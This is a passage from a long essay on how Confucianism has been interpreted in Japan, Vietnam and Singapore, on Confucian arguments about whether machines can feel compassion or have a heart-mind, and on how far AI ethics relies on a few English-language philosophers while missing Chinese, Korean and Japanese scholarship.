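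Inoue Tetsujirō, a philosophy professor, represented what Nakajima calls Confucianism for the nation. His 1900 book presented the Japanese followers of Wang Yangming as a source of "national morality". As evidence, he pointed to the discipline of the Japanese troops helping to suppress the Boxer Rebellion in China. Ishizaki Tōgoku, who founded a Wang Yangming society in Osaka in 1907, represented Confucianism for the people. His magazine honoured Nakae Chōmin, the translator of Rousseau's *Social Contract*, and he tried to publish it in Esperanto. He also supported the "new commoners", whose families had been outcastes. Nakajima calls the two movements twins, because Inoue also described Wang Yangming's school as a doctrine for commoners. When the state executed the socialist Kōtoku Shūsui in 1911, Inoue connected Wang Yangming's teaching with socialism and treated Ishizaki's society as dangerous.

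Ishizaki fits poorly with Chen's scheme, in which loyalty comes first in Japan. At the time, Liang Qichao, Sun Yat-sen and other Chinese exiles and students in Japan came across this modern version of Wang Yangming. They took home the belief that his teaching had inspired the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which began Japan's modernisation. Nakajima doubts this, and another Japanese scholar he cites found only one Wang Yangming follower of the period who took part in it. So a Chinese interpreter of Wang Yangming may be repeating a Japanese interpretation without knowing it.

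Shibusawa Eiichi (1840–1931) put Confucius to more practical use. He founded Japan's first modern bank and was involved in about 500 companies, and in *Analects and the Abacus* (1916) he argued that morality and business need each other. He relied on *Analects* 4.5, where Confucius says that everyone wants wealth and rank but a gentleman will not keep them if he got them wrongly. Shibusawa concluded that Confucius objected only to dishonest profit, and he blamed Zhu Xi's school for teaching that virtue and money-making are incompatible. His reading of 4.5 is sound, but in 4.16 Confucius says that the gentleman understands what is right and the petty man understands profit, which gives some support to the reading Shibusawa opposed.

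Nakajima writes that Confucianism disappeared from Japanese social experience after the Second World War. The businessman Shibusawa has been pictured on the 10,000-yen note since July 2024, and Japanese managers still read him, so he may now reach more Japanese readers than any Confucian teacher.

### Vietnam: revolutionary virtues

Vietnam's ruling Communist Party became an interpreter of Confucian values through its founder, Hồ Chí Minh, who came from a family of Confucian scholars. In October 1945, weeks after declaring independence, he hosted the autumn rite for Confucius at Hanoi's Temple of Literature with the recently abdicated emperor beside him, whereas Mao's government never did anything comparable.

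Nguyen Nam, another contributor to Ames and Hershock, examines a handbook for Party workers that Hồ wrote in 1947 under the name X.Y.Z. It lists five revolutionary virtues: humanity, righteousness, knowledge, courage and integrity. The first three come from the Five Constants, but courage and integrity replace ritual and trustworthiness. Hồ also changed what the words mean. For him, a humane person must fight anyone who harms the Party or the people, and is the first to endure hardship and the last to enjoy happiness, a saying he adapted from an eleventh-century Chinese official. A righteous person has nothing to hide from the Party.

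Hồ's best-known revision concerns loyalty, which people had owed to the king, and filial piety, which they had owed to their parents. He told soldiers and officials to be loyal to the country, or in a later version to the Party, and filial towards the people. The classics often describe a good ruler as father and mother of his people, but Hồ made officials the people's children. That could be a demanding standard for a government, but the Party decides what the people need, and the handbook has no counterpart to Mencius's passages on removing a tyrant.

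Nguyễn Khắc Viện, a doctor and communist who lived in France until 1963, tried to explain the connection in an essay he published there in 1962. He argued that Confucians and Marxists both concentrate on improving society and make no promises about an afterlife, so a Confucian could become a Marxist more easily than a Christian or a Buddhist could. He distinguished the mandarin's Confucianism, which served the bureaucracy, from the scholar's humane Confucianism, which he found in Hồ. A Hanoi publisher had the essay translated but could not get permission to print it, and it came out in Vietnamese only in 1993, after the Party had begun its reforms. Viện meanwhile sent the country's leaders about thirty letters and recommendations, many of them critical, but the public saw none of them at the time. Confucius told ministers to criticize their rulers when they were wrong, and the Party's handling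 of the letters shows that its version of Confucianism left little room for this.

### Singapore hires its interpreters

Singapore went further than any other government in commissioning scholars to interpret Confucianism. The National Library Board (2018) traces the project to two official reports from 1979 that raised concerns that schools were neglecting moral values. Robert Balhetchet, a Catholic priest who directed the moral education programme, advised the government to keep religion and moral education separate. Goh Keng Swee, the deputy prime minister and education minister, sided with officials who thought religious teaching would produce honest citizens. In 1982 the government announced that all pupils in their last two years of secondary school would study one religion.

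Many Chinese families in Singapore followed no religion on the list, so the government added Confucian Ethics. Goh later explained, at a conference in Qufu in 1987, that many Chinese Singaporeans called themselves Buddhist, Daoist or non-religious but had absorbed Confucian ideas from their parents without noticing. He also said older people's values were having less influence on the young.

Singapore had few specialists, so in 1982 it invited eight scholars from the United States and Taiwan, including Tu Weiming, a philosopher at Harvard, and the historian Yu Ying-shih. They lectured, met officials and advised on what the course should contain. A team at the education ministry then wrote the textbook with Tu and Yu as consultants, in two volumes of twenty lessons each. The government also set up an Institute of East Asian Philosophies, which brought in researchers from abroad and co-hosted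 the Qufu conference. By the late 1980s Singapore was helping mainland China study Confucius again, when many mainland scholars were only beginning to write about him freely.

The course began in 1984 as a pilot, with 15 schools teaching it in Chinese and 18 in English, and reached all schools in 1986. Pupils had three lessons a week and could take an examination that counted towards pre-university admission. The ministry banned preaching, prayer and religious objects from the classroom. Pupils chose their subject with their parents' consent, and a family that wanted none of the options had to apply to the ministry for an exemption.

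By 1989 fewer than a fifth of the pupils in Singapore's programme were taking Confucian Ethics, and more than twice as many were taking Buddhist Studies. Since about three-quarters of Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese, the course probably attracted only about a quarter of the families it was meant for. Goh may have been right that the other families held Confucian values without calling them Confucian, but most of them did not want the government's version as a school subject.

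In a 1988 study for the government, sociologists at the National University of Singapore concluded that the compulsory programme had compromised the state's neutrality, because choosing which religions to teach looked like favouring them. Tony Tan, by then education minister, also feared that growing religious feeling could damage relations between communities. After hearings with parents, teachers and religious leaders, the government announced in October 1989 that it would drop the requirement, and a secular civics course replaced it. None of the reasons that the National Library Board records for ending the course concerns the scholars' reading of Confucius.

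The scheme had merits as a way of finding interpreters. The scholars were eminent, their names were public, and anyone could buy the textbook and criticise it. But the government chose the scholars and had already decided what the teaching was for. Tu has long distinguished Confucian ethics from what he calls politicised Confucianism, in which rulers use the teaching to demand obedience. A consultant could draw that distinction in a lecture, but the ministry decided what went into the lessons. Confucian Singaporeans had no body of their own that could accept or reject the result. The most direct verdict came from pupils and parents, who mostly chose another option.

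### Can a machine feel compassion?

Suppose a hospital care robot detects that a patient has fallen, hurries over and speaks to her in a concerned tone. Its behaviour suggests the compassion that Mencius described in his story of the child at the well. The positions taken in the Four-Seven debate have implications for whether the robot feels such compassion, though none of the debaters considered machines.

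Yi I held that every feeling begins when material force stirs in response to something outside. His followers would ask whether anything in the robot is stirred, or whether it only moves and speaks. If something were stirred, they would judge the robot's feelings as they judge human ones, by whether they were well regulated. Yi Hwang's followers would ask where the robot's concern came from. If a company had trained it to sound warm because patients liked it, his followers could call this the mistake he warned against, taking what people desire for moral principle.

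A second Korean debate, the Horak debate of 1709–1715, bears more directly on whether a robot could have compassion. Yi Kan held that human beings and other creatures share the same nature, and Han Wŏnjin denied this. A follower of Han could rule out a robot's compassion simply because a robot isn't human. A follower of Yi Kan could not rule it out on that ground, and would have to ask whether the robot's material allows the shared nature to show itself.

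Ogura Kizō, a Japanese scholar who also wrote for Ames and Hershock, suggests a third approach. He argues that Confucius was an animist, in the special sense that life appears in a thing when a community comes to perceive it there. In Japan, people may treat one stone as a *kami*, or god, and kick another aside. Ogura understands *ren* similarly, as a life that exists between people. On this account, a robot might share in *ren* if the patients on its ward had come to regard it as alive, while an identical robot in a warehouse would not. Few specialists would accept his picture of Confucius, and he rejects a leading Japanese translator's version of one of the key passages he relies on.

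In his handbook, Hồ Chí Minh defines humanity as loving one's comrades and compatriots and helping them wholeheartedly, so a reader of it might care less about what the robot feels than about whom it serves. By Chenyang Li's argument from the Chinese classics, the robot would not have *ren*. A scholar from Beijing could explain Mencius's example of the child at the well to all of these people, but would need Korean sources to know why Yi Kan's followers would not rule the robot out.

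## How far AI ethics depends on a few English-language philosophers

Most AI researchers who want a Confucian idea look for a book or article in English, and Korean debates seldom reach them. Critics can therefore charge that AI papers on Confucianism or Daoism cite the same few authors, that one school's reading passes for the whole tradition, and that AI systems learn that reading. Anyone could test the first claim by counting citations. The last is much harder to test because it concerns how AI systems behave.

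The philosophers who write in English about Confucianism and machines disagree about role ethics, virtue ethics and whether a robot can be virtuous at all, so they probably don't form a single school. The charge of relying on one school applies mainly to researchers who cite only one of these philosophers, since citing them all would bring in their disagreements too.

### What reviews have counted

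No published review seems to have counted whom AI papers cite on Confucianism or Daoism, but several come close. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 papers on alignment with human values. They found these by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers up to November 2023, and by checking the reference lists of the papers they kept. They excluded 13 papers because no English version was available. They sorted what the papers said into themes, such as the difficulty of reconciling different ethical systems, but did not count the philosophers cited.

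The method used to collect the papers shows how a few authors could become dominant without anyone intending it. Being cited by papers already in the collection helped a paper get in, and a quarter of the collection was added that way. Articles in Chinese were not eligible.

McKinlay and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Zoshak and Dew, who found that Western ethical values dominated the design of artificial moral agents, machines built to make moral decisions. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues more broadly that Asian and African ethics remain marginal in philosophy and AI ethics. If so, the larger problem is that few researchers cite Confucians at all. A neglected subject could also depend on a handful of regular authors, but neither work measures that.

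White, Samuel and Jones (2024), in *Mapping the ethic-theoretical foundations of artificial intelligence research*, found that AI ethics papers seldom draw on the major works of ethics and have little connection with one another. This is some evidence against the claim that the field depends on a few philosophers, since papers that relied on the same few would be connected through them. But the finding covers AI ethics in general, and the small Confucian part may differ. Junhua Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022) reviews Chinese academics' concerns about AI and the solutions they prefer, but does not address this dependence.

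The best evidence that AI ethics depends on a small circle of philosophers is anecdotal. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), David Gunkel did not mention Asian philosophy in his 2012 book on the moral status of machines, and in 2018 he discussed it a little, through other writers. In 2020 he wrote an article about Confucianism in reply to one by Qin Zhu and colleagues, paying special attention to the overlap between Confucianism and his own view that moral status depends on social relations. Luciano Floridi, one of the best-known philosophers of information, reported in 2013 that other philosophers had noticed Confucian and Daoist overtones in his work, and said these were "unplanned".

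Gunkel's article suggests how a narrow literature could give a distorted picture of Confucianism. Writers naturally take up the parts of the tradition that resemble what they already believe. A reader who knew only Gunkel's article would learn about relationships but perhaps little about ritual or Heaven. A field with a hundred authors could produce the same distortion if they all came to Confucius with the same theory.

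### What technical papers cite

Papers on alignment methods often cite none of the modern philosophers. *PRISM* (2025), a framework for balancing several moral perspectives in one AI system, gives Confucian ethics four sentences and cites only translations of the *Analects* and *Mencius*. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) lists in its references a volume with the same title as James Legge's Victorian translation. Ghasemi and Crowley cite one source for their sentence on *ren*.

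A researcher who cites a translation still depends on the translator's interpretation. Someone who uses Legge's "perfect virtue" for *ren* relies on Legge as much as another researcher relies on Ames, and is less likely to realise it.

Jiang and colleagues, who matched the Five Constants to four of Schwartz's values, are more open about their sources. An appendix gives references for each virtue, so it is possible to count them. The count covers a single paper, chosen because its references are so explicit, and cannot serve as an estimate for the field. The account of Confucianism contains 12 citations of ten works:

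| Subject | Works cited |
|---|---|
| Confucianism in general | A textbook by Xinzhong Yao; a general dictionary of philosophy |
| *ren* (matched to Benevolence) | The Penguin *Analects*, translated by D. C. Lau (cited twice); a book on *Mencius* by Nan Huaijin |
| *yi* (Conformity) | A 1972 article by Chung-ying Cheng |
| *li* (Tradition) | An encyclopedia entry by Justin Tiwald; a world religions textbook; Wing-tsit Chan's 1963 anthology; a 1962 collection edited by Arthur Wright and Denis Twitchett |
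| *zhi* and *xin* (Security) | Wright and Twitchett again; an encyclopedia of Confucianism edited by Yao |

Apart from two citations of the *Analects* itself, the appendix has ten citations, which go to eight interpreters if each pair of authors counts as one. The five most cited account for seven of the ten. None of the eight is a philosopher known for writing about Confucian machines, and neither Ames nor Rosemont appears. Nan Huaijin was a popular lay teacher who encouraged children to recite the classics, so the revivalists are represented. Seven of the ten works also appear in the references of free online encyclopedia articles on the same virtues, and some of the appendix's wording is very similar to that of the articles. General reference articles may therefore have shaped the appendix more than any school of philosophy did.

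### What a specialist would dispute

Jiang and colleagues cite no source for their weakest match, between *yi* and Conformity. They cite Cheng for the idea that *yi* takes creative insight and a balanced understanding of the situation, but Cheng's argument counts against the match. Schwartz published his list of values in 1992, twenty years after Cheng's article, so Cheng could not have had it in mind.

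A specialist would also question matching *ren* with Benevolence, even though translators render *ren* as "benevolence". Schwartz defines Benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, and puts concern for all people and for nature under Universalism. But the child at the well in *Mencius* 2A6 is a stranger, and in 1A7 Mencius urges a king to extend the care he gives his own elders to other people's. Jiang and colleagues assign Universalism to "Modern Liberalism", the set of values they contrast with Confucianism, so a chatbot that followed Mencius and urged a user to help a stranger's child could score as liberal. The match does have some basis, because Confucians teach that love begins in the family and is stronger there.

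*Li* involves judging customs as well as keeping them. In *Analects* 9.3 Confucius accepts a new fashion for silk ceremonial caps because they are cheaper, but refuses to follow people who have begun to bow at the top of the steps instead of the bottom, because he thinks it arrogant. The appendix matches *zhi* and *xin* to Security because they contribute to a stable society, but so does almost every virtue.

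The scores are another reason to doubt the match. With no instructions about values, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.41 out of 5 for Confucianism and 2.66 for liberalism, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 model averaged 3.29 and 2.67. It would be surprising if two American models were more Confucian than liberal by default. Part of the gap probably arises because the liberal set includes Hedonism and Stimulation, which sensible advice on a moral dilemma seldom expresses. Answers may score well on the Confucian set mostly by being cautious and polite. Three human judges agreed closely with the AI judge, but they were judging whether an answer showed values such as Tradition, not whether those values amount to Confucianism.

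Jiang and colleagues oversimplified liberalism no less than Confucianism, though liberalism has many philosophers to cite. Their appendix mentions neither John Stuart Mill nor John Rawls. To connect liberalism with happiness, and so with Hedonism, they cite three books titled *The Pursuit of Happiness*, while conceding that the connection may be an oversimplification. Since both traditions were oversimplified, the main cause was probably the attempt to express each as four items from a psychologist's list. A longer and more varied list of Confucian scholars would not have prevented the oversimplification.

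### In defence of a short list

Researchers may cite the same people because those people do good work. Chan's anthology has introduced students to Chinese philosophy for sixty years, and it is a reasonable choice for an engineer who has only one afternoon to study Confucianism.

English-language authors are not necessarily Western. Chan, Cheng and Yao were born and educated in China before they taught abroad. JeeLoo Liu comes from Taiwan, and Chenyang Li from mainland China. They can read the commentaries that most AI researchers cannot, which is good evidence that outsiders did not invent the Confucianism in AI papers. But birthplace does not settle disputes among Confucians, since Jiang Qing and Li Minghui both read the classics in the original and disagree about democracy. Authors who write for English-speaking philosophers also have reason to choose topics and terms those readers know,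 which was part of Ames and Rosemont's complaint about the vocabulary of virtue.

The most persuasive defence of this concentration is that the field is small. The five most cited of the eight interpreters in the appendix have 70 per cent of the citations, but any five would have 62.5 per cent if the citations were shared equally. If only a dozen people wrote regularly about Confucianism and AI, the five most cited would get at least about 42 per cent.

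A citation study would therefore need to compare AI papers with philosophy journals. Suppose five authors received 60 per cent of the citations of modern interpreters in AI papers about Confucianism, but only 15 per cent in philosophy journals. AI researchers would then be relying on a narrower group than the specialists do. If the figure were 60 per cent in both, AI ethics would have inherited the concentration from comparative philosophy.

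### Whether the papers reach the machines

There is little evidence that this literature influences what developers write. When Anthropic published an early list of principles for Claude in 2023, it named sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles about non-Western audiences mention no philosopher. There are personal links, such as Shannon Vallor's work with Google as an AI ethicist after *Technology and the Virtues* came out, but nobody seems to have shown that her account of Confucius affected a product.

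The papers also make up a tiny part of the training text. If there were 200 of them in English, each 8,000 words long, they would come to about two million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the papers would be about one part in seven million. Popular books, translations and web pages about Confucius amount to far more text, so they will influence a model's advice on family duty much more than anything Ames wrote, as will the people who rated the model's earlier answers.

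The charge that AI ethics depends on a few English-language philosophers is most plausible for questions about Confucianism and AI, because the model has little else to draw on. If a student asks what Confucius would say about care robots, the model may well repeat Vallor, Wong or Liu, and a chatbot that searches the web will probably find their papers first. The effect could be circular, since a researcher who asked a chatbot for a Confucian view of robots might get back the views of the few people who had recently published on the subject.

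Chinese developers have another route, in which English-language philosophers have no obvious part. *Flames* (2023), a Chinese-language test of whether models have acceptable values, requires answers that "correctly reflect" concepts such as harmony, *ren*, *li* and *zhongyong*, the doctrine of the mean. The paper translates *li* as "courtesy", which is narrower than what Wong means by ritual. The graders decide which answers are correct, so a model trained to do well on such a test would learn their interpretation of Confucianism.

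### What would show distortion

A narrow literature, one that relies on few interpreters, becomes distorted if it leads readers or machines to a view of the tradition that competent people from rival schools would reject. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European AI guidelines, may be an example. It describes Confucian harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict. The *Doctrine of the Mean* does connect harmony with measured emotions, but Yan Ying describes a minister who brings harmony by telling the ruler what is wrong with his plan, which causes conflict. Whatever chatbots say, a European official who relied on the comparison could come away with the distorted view that Confucianism offers no grounds for criticising a government.

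To find out whether a reading of Confucianism distorts a model's behaviour, researchers would have to compare that behaviour under different readings. They could give one model two sets of instructions, one containing the four values that Jiang and colleagues chose and the other describing the Five Constants, with *yi* as a duty to do right even against a superior's wishes. The model would answer the same dilemmas under each set, such as that of a young nurse whose head of department has ordered the wrong dose. Confucian scholars, teachers and practitioners from several countries would rate the answers without knowing which instructions produced them. If raters of every school found the answers under the first set too deferential, the choice of reading would have distorted the result.

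That experiment would not show whether reliance on a few authors was to blame. To test this, two teams of equal skill could each write a Confucian constitution, one using only the five most cited English-language interpreters and the other using anyone in any language. If raters could not tell which model had followed which constitution, the short reading list would have done little harm. If they consistently preferred the model that followed the second constitution, developers would have a reason to pay for translators.

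## What Chinese, Korean and Japanese scholarship on AI ethics says that English readers miss

Di Toro searched CNKI, China's main academic database, and found 151 articles on AI ethics from the first half of 2025 alone. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre, wrote in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that little if any of Chinese philosophers' discussion of AI's threats and ethics had reached Western-language media.

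*中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The state of AI ethics research in China"), a Japanese-language survey by Hou Naizhen (2022) of Hokkaido University, covers notable Chinese work from July 2017 to January 2021. Much of it would be familiar to an English reader. Wang Tian'en builds on Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, and Dai Yibin uses the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to ask what people might owe a care robot. The specialists in Chinese thought add arguments that English surveys leave out. Hou's summaries need some care, since they place the Ming thinker Wang Yangming in the Song dynasty.

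### Two replies to JeeLoo Liu

JeeLoo Liu presented the first version of her robot rules in English in 2017, and a Chinese journal published a translation the next year. This version had only three of the seven rules in her later version: loyalty, reciprocity and humanity. In 2020 two Chinese philosophers published criticisms, which Hou summarises.

Wu Tongli objected that trolley problems leave out too much. Liu wants a self-driving car to protect its passengers first, but Wu thought a car might reasonably put a pregnant woman or a child crossing the road ahead of them. He used "ideal rule-ism" for the belief that designers can write rules for every moral situation and that a robot will avoid moral danger by following them strictly. He also thought Liu had oversimplified loyalty, reciprocity and humanity, virtues that Wu took to describe how a person responds to a community as circumstances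 change. In Wu's view, Liu had reduced loyalty to sticking to a job, reciprocity to a list of forbidden acts, and humanity to asking permission to do good and refusing to help with evil.

Fang Xudong, of East China Normal University in Shanghai, argued that a robot that puts its role first may become morally indifferent. A delivery robot that rolled past Mencius's child at the edge of the well would arguably break none of Liu's three rules, because it would be doing its job and imposing nothing on anyone. Liu said a robot should prefer inaction when acting and not acting would both hurt someone, but saving this child hurts nobody. She would need a rule that requires the rescue, since Confucians praise people who act from humanity or conscience, whatever their job.

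Fang's other objection is weaker. He says a robot that may never act on its own judgement must be so unintelligent that it is only a machine. But a clever official can keep to the business of his own office, as *Analects* 8.14 advises.

Liu's later rule about doing what is appropriate addresses part of Wu's complaint, whether or not she had read him. The rule about roles still comes first, so Fang's point about indifference still applies. Di Toro, writing in English in 2026, draws on Liu's later rules with approval but does not mention Wu or Fang.

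### Whether a machine can have a heart-mind

Many Chinese articles discuss whether a machine can have *xin*, the heart-mind, which Chinese thinkers regard as the seat of thought and feeling. In 2018 the Confucius Academy in Guiyang held a winter debate on whether the Confucian distinction between humans and beasts also applies to robots. The distinction goes back to *Mencius* 4B19, which says that humans differ only slightly from animals, and that ordinary people lose this difference while the gentleman keeps it.

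Several speakers published their arguments in 2019, and Hou summarises three. Dong Ping said that Confucians had separated humans from beasts to assert the dignity of human life, and that separating humans from machines should serve the same purpose. Wu Genyou wanted the distinction to stop technology from alienating people and making society more unequal. In an argument that owes more to Kant than to Mencius, Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui said that robots lack self-consciousness and therefore free will, which morality requires.

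Writing on compassion, Fu Changzhen argued that a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations, whereas people also have natural feelings, and that a sense of responsibility depends on empathy. Her argument does not explain how an observer could tell a natural feeling from a good reaction.

Zhang Jing (2022), in *On the Viewpoint of Robots with Human Mind*, takes a metaphysical approach to whether robots have minds. Confucian and Buddhist thinkers often distinguish *ti*, the substance of a thing, from *yong*, its function. An old Buddhist example is a lamp and its light. People who credit robots with minds argue that a mind needs no inner subject, and that anything that performs a mind's functions has a mind. Zhang replies that mental activity does have an inner subject, and that a mind is both substance and function. On this view, a robot that comforts a widow performs a function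 of mind but lacks its substance. A defender of the robot could answer that the widow is comforted all the same, and Zhang would then have to say what she is missing.

The roboticist Chen Xiaoping says that people usually don't care whether a robot's feelings are real, and asks whether society should accept this attitude or correct it. In Hou's account, people who took part in an experiment with Jiajia, a conversational robot from Chen's university, felt that it was neither a person nor a thing.

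Other writers discuss the heart-mind using Japanese philosophy and Buddhist texts. Xu Yingjin (2023), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Can AI have imagination?") that AI can never have full human imagination. He takes his account of imagination from Miki Kiyoshi, a Japanese philosopher who died in 1945, and finds in it four features: embodiment, will, practice and social cohesion. Xu argues that ChatGPT cannot understand expressions whose meaning depends on bodily feeling, because it has no body. He thinks a robot with a body would still have some of this difficulty, because it is not made of the same material as living things. Han Xiao (2020), in *机器之心* ("The heart of the machine"), argues from Theravada Buddhist scriptures that today's AI is not a sentient being, since it feels neither pleasure nor pain and cannot accumulate karma. Zhu Min (2020),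 in *人工智能的“心識”限度* ("The limits of AI's mind"), uses the *Cheng weishi lun*, a Chinese classic of another Buddhist school, to look for the limits of AI methods.

Some Confucians take a friendlier view of machines. They draw on the Neo-Confucian idea that all things form one body, and on Wang Yangming, who extended the sympathy people feel for their relatives to birds, plants and stones. As Hou reports, Peng Guoxiang argues that the fear of AI depends on putting humans at the centre of the world. He thinks that if an AI had consciousness and feelings, people should treat it as a human-like creature that might become a friend. Zhu Cheng thinks AI connects people to the world because it is both an extension of human will and an object they encounter.

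Sun Luyi's *王陽明の「良知」の再検討* ("Wang Yangming's 'innate knowing' reconsidered"), a Japanese article that is not about AI, raises a difficulty for anyone who bases an ethics of machines on Wang. Scholars generally hold that innate knowing, Wang's term for the inborn ability to judge right and wrong, belongs only to humans. But Wang also identified it with heavenly principle, which all things have. If the general view is right, Wang gives people a reason to be kind to machines but no reason to trust a machine's moral judgement. If all things have innate knowing, a machine might share in it, a question close to the one that divided Yi Kan and Han Wŏnjin in Korea.

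### Robots for the dead and for ageing parents

Chinese companies already sell simulations of people who have died. In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang Zhenhui of Tsinghua University considers them in light of Confucian mourning. Wang argues that a family member who depended on such a chatbot would upset the balance between expressing grief fully and restraining it, and that treating the chatbot as a replacement for the dead would be disrespectful to them. Wang would therefore use it only in the rites. In ancient sacrifices a living person, the personator, sat in for the ancestor. Wooden tablets later replaced the personator, and portraits replaced the tablets. Wang suggests that a machine could come next, acting the part of the ancestor and giving the spirit something to attach itself to while the family pays its respects.

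English readers do have some work on the subject. In 2020 the American philosopher Alexis Elder used ancient Chinese arguments about funerals to assess chatbots of the dead. The most distinctive part of Wang's proposal is its idea of the machine as a vehicle for a spirit. A developer who does not believe in spirits could still adopt some of the proposal, for example by making the simulation available only on the anniversary of the death and at the grave-sweeping festival. Under that rule, the widower in Durban could not talk to his wife's voice every night.

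Korean work often starts from the care of parents. Lee Young-eui of Korea University, in *인공지능 시대에서 구현된 효(孝) 사상* ("Filial piety embodied in the age of AI"), says that young East Asians feel they must choose between caring for their parents themselves and leaving it to a robot. Lee tries to avoid this choice by using enactivism, the theory that the mind arises from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. Enactivism is Western, so Korean scholarship differs here in the question it uses the theory to answer. Chinese authors have also written on robot care. *AI阿铁可以行孝吗* ("Can the AI Ah Tie practise filial piety?") assesses it by both Confucian ethics and the ethics of care, much as Vallor and Wong do in English.

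The 2021 Korean article *Making a Confucian Sage out of AI* treats AI as a way to develop Korean philosophy, whereas most writers ask what Confucianism can do for AI. Its subtitle describes an experimental philosophy that would lay the foundations of Korean philosophy, and its keywords include deep learning and the embodied mind. Trying to build a sage could test a theory of sagehood. If Yi Hwang and Yi I were both right about what a sage does but disagreed about where his feelings come from, an engineer would have to decide whether the difference changes the design.

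### Industry and state plans

Many Chinese authors write for officials and companies at home. According to Hou's summary, Chen Xiaoping, who heads the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, argues that slowing an industry because it has problems only delays their solution. He also says automation is unavoidable because many factories struggle to find workers for monotonous jobs, which he considers contrary to human nature. A European trade unionist might reply that better pay would also fill the jobs, but both would be discussing the same problem.

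Other articles also follow state priorities closely. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究* ("A review of AI's ethical problems and their governance"), propose a framework for Chinese conditions and say that it meets the state's need for theory during the five-year plan that began in 2026. Zhang and Yu (2024), in *机器无心人有心* ("Machines have no heart, people do"), argue that biased data and algorithms have exposed human prejudices. They want Chinese AI products to have a "Chinese heart". In Chinese, the phrase sounds the same as "Chinese chip", a slogan of the semiconductor industry, but a translation would lose that connection.

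Daoist language also appears in this literature. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei recommend letting "the Way govern technique" and following nature. Their practical advice is to assess projects in advance, adjust the rules as technology changes and review the results at each stage, which an official could accept without knowing Daoist thought.

A 2026 article, *人工智能价值对齐中的元价值规范探析* ("Meta-value norms in AI value alignment"), defends top-down rules, which most English-language Confucian work on AI criticises. It replies to Chinese critics who want values to develop from below, through people living with machines or through an exchange of reasons. It proposes one abstract standard, that humans and machines must live together in a way everyone could adopt. It would let any more specific goal be revised, provided that whoever revises it gives the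 fullest reasons possible.

### The bridges

Bing Song's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021) is the best-known collection of Chinese philosophers on AI in English. UDN's columnist credits it with opening the field, partly because it discusses the cosmology of the *Yijing*, or *Book of Changes*. Di Toro's article draws on it for Robin Wang's Daoist argument that AI cannot grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity of things that generate themselves. But the book came out before ChatGPT, and at least two of its contributors, Wang, who teaches in Los Angeles, and Chenyang Li, who teaches in Singapore, had already published in English.

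Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul publishes the English-language *Journal of Confucian Philosophy and Culture*. In it, Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024) asks whether "Confucian AI" is a contradiction in terms, since *Analects* 2.12 says that a gentleman is not a vessel, or tool. Seok answers that a system could learn its duties from its role and its relations with users instead of following programmed rules. He ends by asking whether the heart-mind is computational, and says that the future of the field depends on such questions. Although the journal is Korean, Seok teaches in Pennsylvania, and his article cites neither Zhang Jing nor Fu Changzhen, who had already published answers.

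Other channels bring less of this work into English. The *International Journal of Chinese & Comparative Philosophy of Medicine*, published in Hong Kong, prints Chinese articles with English abstracts. In one, Fang (2023) discusses brain implants that use AI. According to the abstract, if people come to think by relying on machines, Confucianism "expresses optimism about its potential triumph". A reader without Chinese cannot tell what "its" refers to. Paul D'Ambrosio, who works at Fang's university, wrote *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (2025) in English, so English readers can follow his whole argument against faith in AI's predictions. Korean ideas also reach English through scholars who present them abroad. *Korean Traditional Values for Harmonious Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), a conference paper, applies *jeong*, a bond of affection that can extend to things as well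 as people, to robots.

Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan, probably has the idea that is easiest to apply outside its own tradition. In City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*, he proposes something like a "Mencian test" alongside the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation seems human. Bai notes that AlphaGo mastered Go but never decided that Go mattered. He asks whether an AI that recognised suffering and gave a perfect compassionate response would show moral intelligence or only a convincing simulation.

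Bai raises this as a question but doesn't give a procedure for answering it. *Mencius* 2A6 suggests one. The person who sees a child about to fall into a well is alarmed, but not because he wants to please the parents, win his neighbours' praise or stop the noise of crying. A tester could check whether an AI still helps when no one will reward it or rate its answer. But developers train models on ratings, so even a model that passed might owe its kindness to people's past approval. Fu would call its response a reaction, and Zhang Jing would call it function without substance. English readers get Bai's question without Fu's and Zhang's answers.

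English-language ideas reach Chinese readers more easily than the reverse. The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (*Wenhui Bao*, 2017) printed a conversation in which Yao Xinzhong asked Roger Ames whether role ethics could survive AI. Ames replied that technology may make contact less human, but that people who order food through WeChat are still part of a network of relationships.

### Why English readers miss the work

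Researchers who search Scopus in English, as McKinlay and colleagues did, will not find most articles on the Chinese database CNKI, and in 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign users' access to some of its collections, including dissertations. Translation is expensive. If a translator charged ten US cents per character, a 12,000-character article would cost $1,200, and the 151 articles that Di Toro found would cost about $181,000.

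English readers can now get machine translations of this work at almost no cost, but the software does not choose what is worth reading or explain difficult terms. Xu Yingjin discusses in a footnote whether to translate Miki's word for imagination with the ordinary Chinese one, because Miki linked it to a German term from Kant. Lin Anwu (2024), in *“人工智能”时代“文明互鉴”之可能* ("Can civilisations learn from each other in the age of AI?"), welcomes translation tools but warns that AI may make cultures more alike. Always translating *xin* as "mind" would be a small example of this.

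Referees may also discourage authors from citing work in Chinese. A referee who cannot read Chinese cannot check the reference, so an author has a reason to cite something in English instead. This is plausible, but we lack good evidence on how often it happens in AI ethics.

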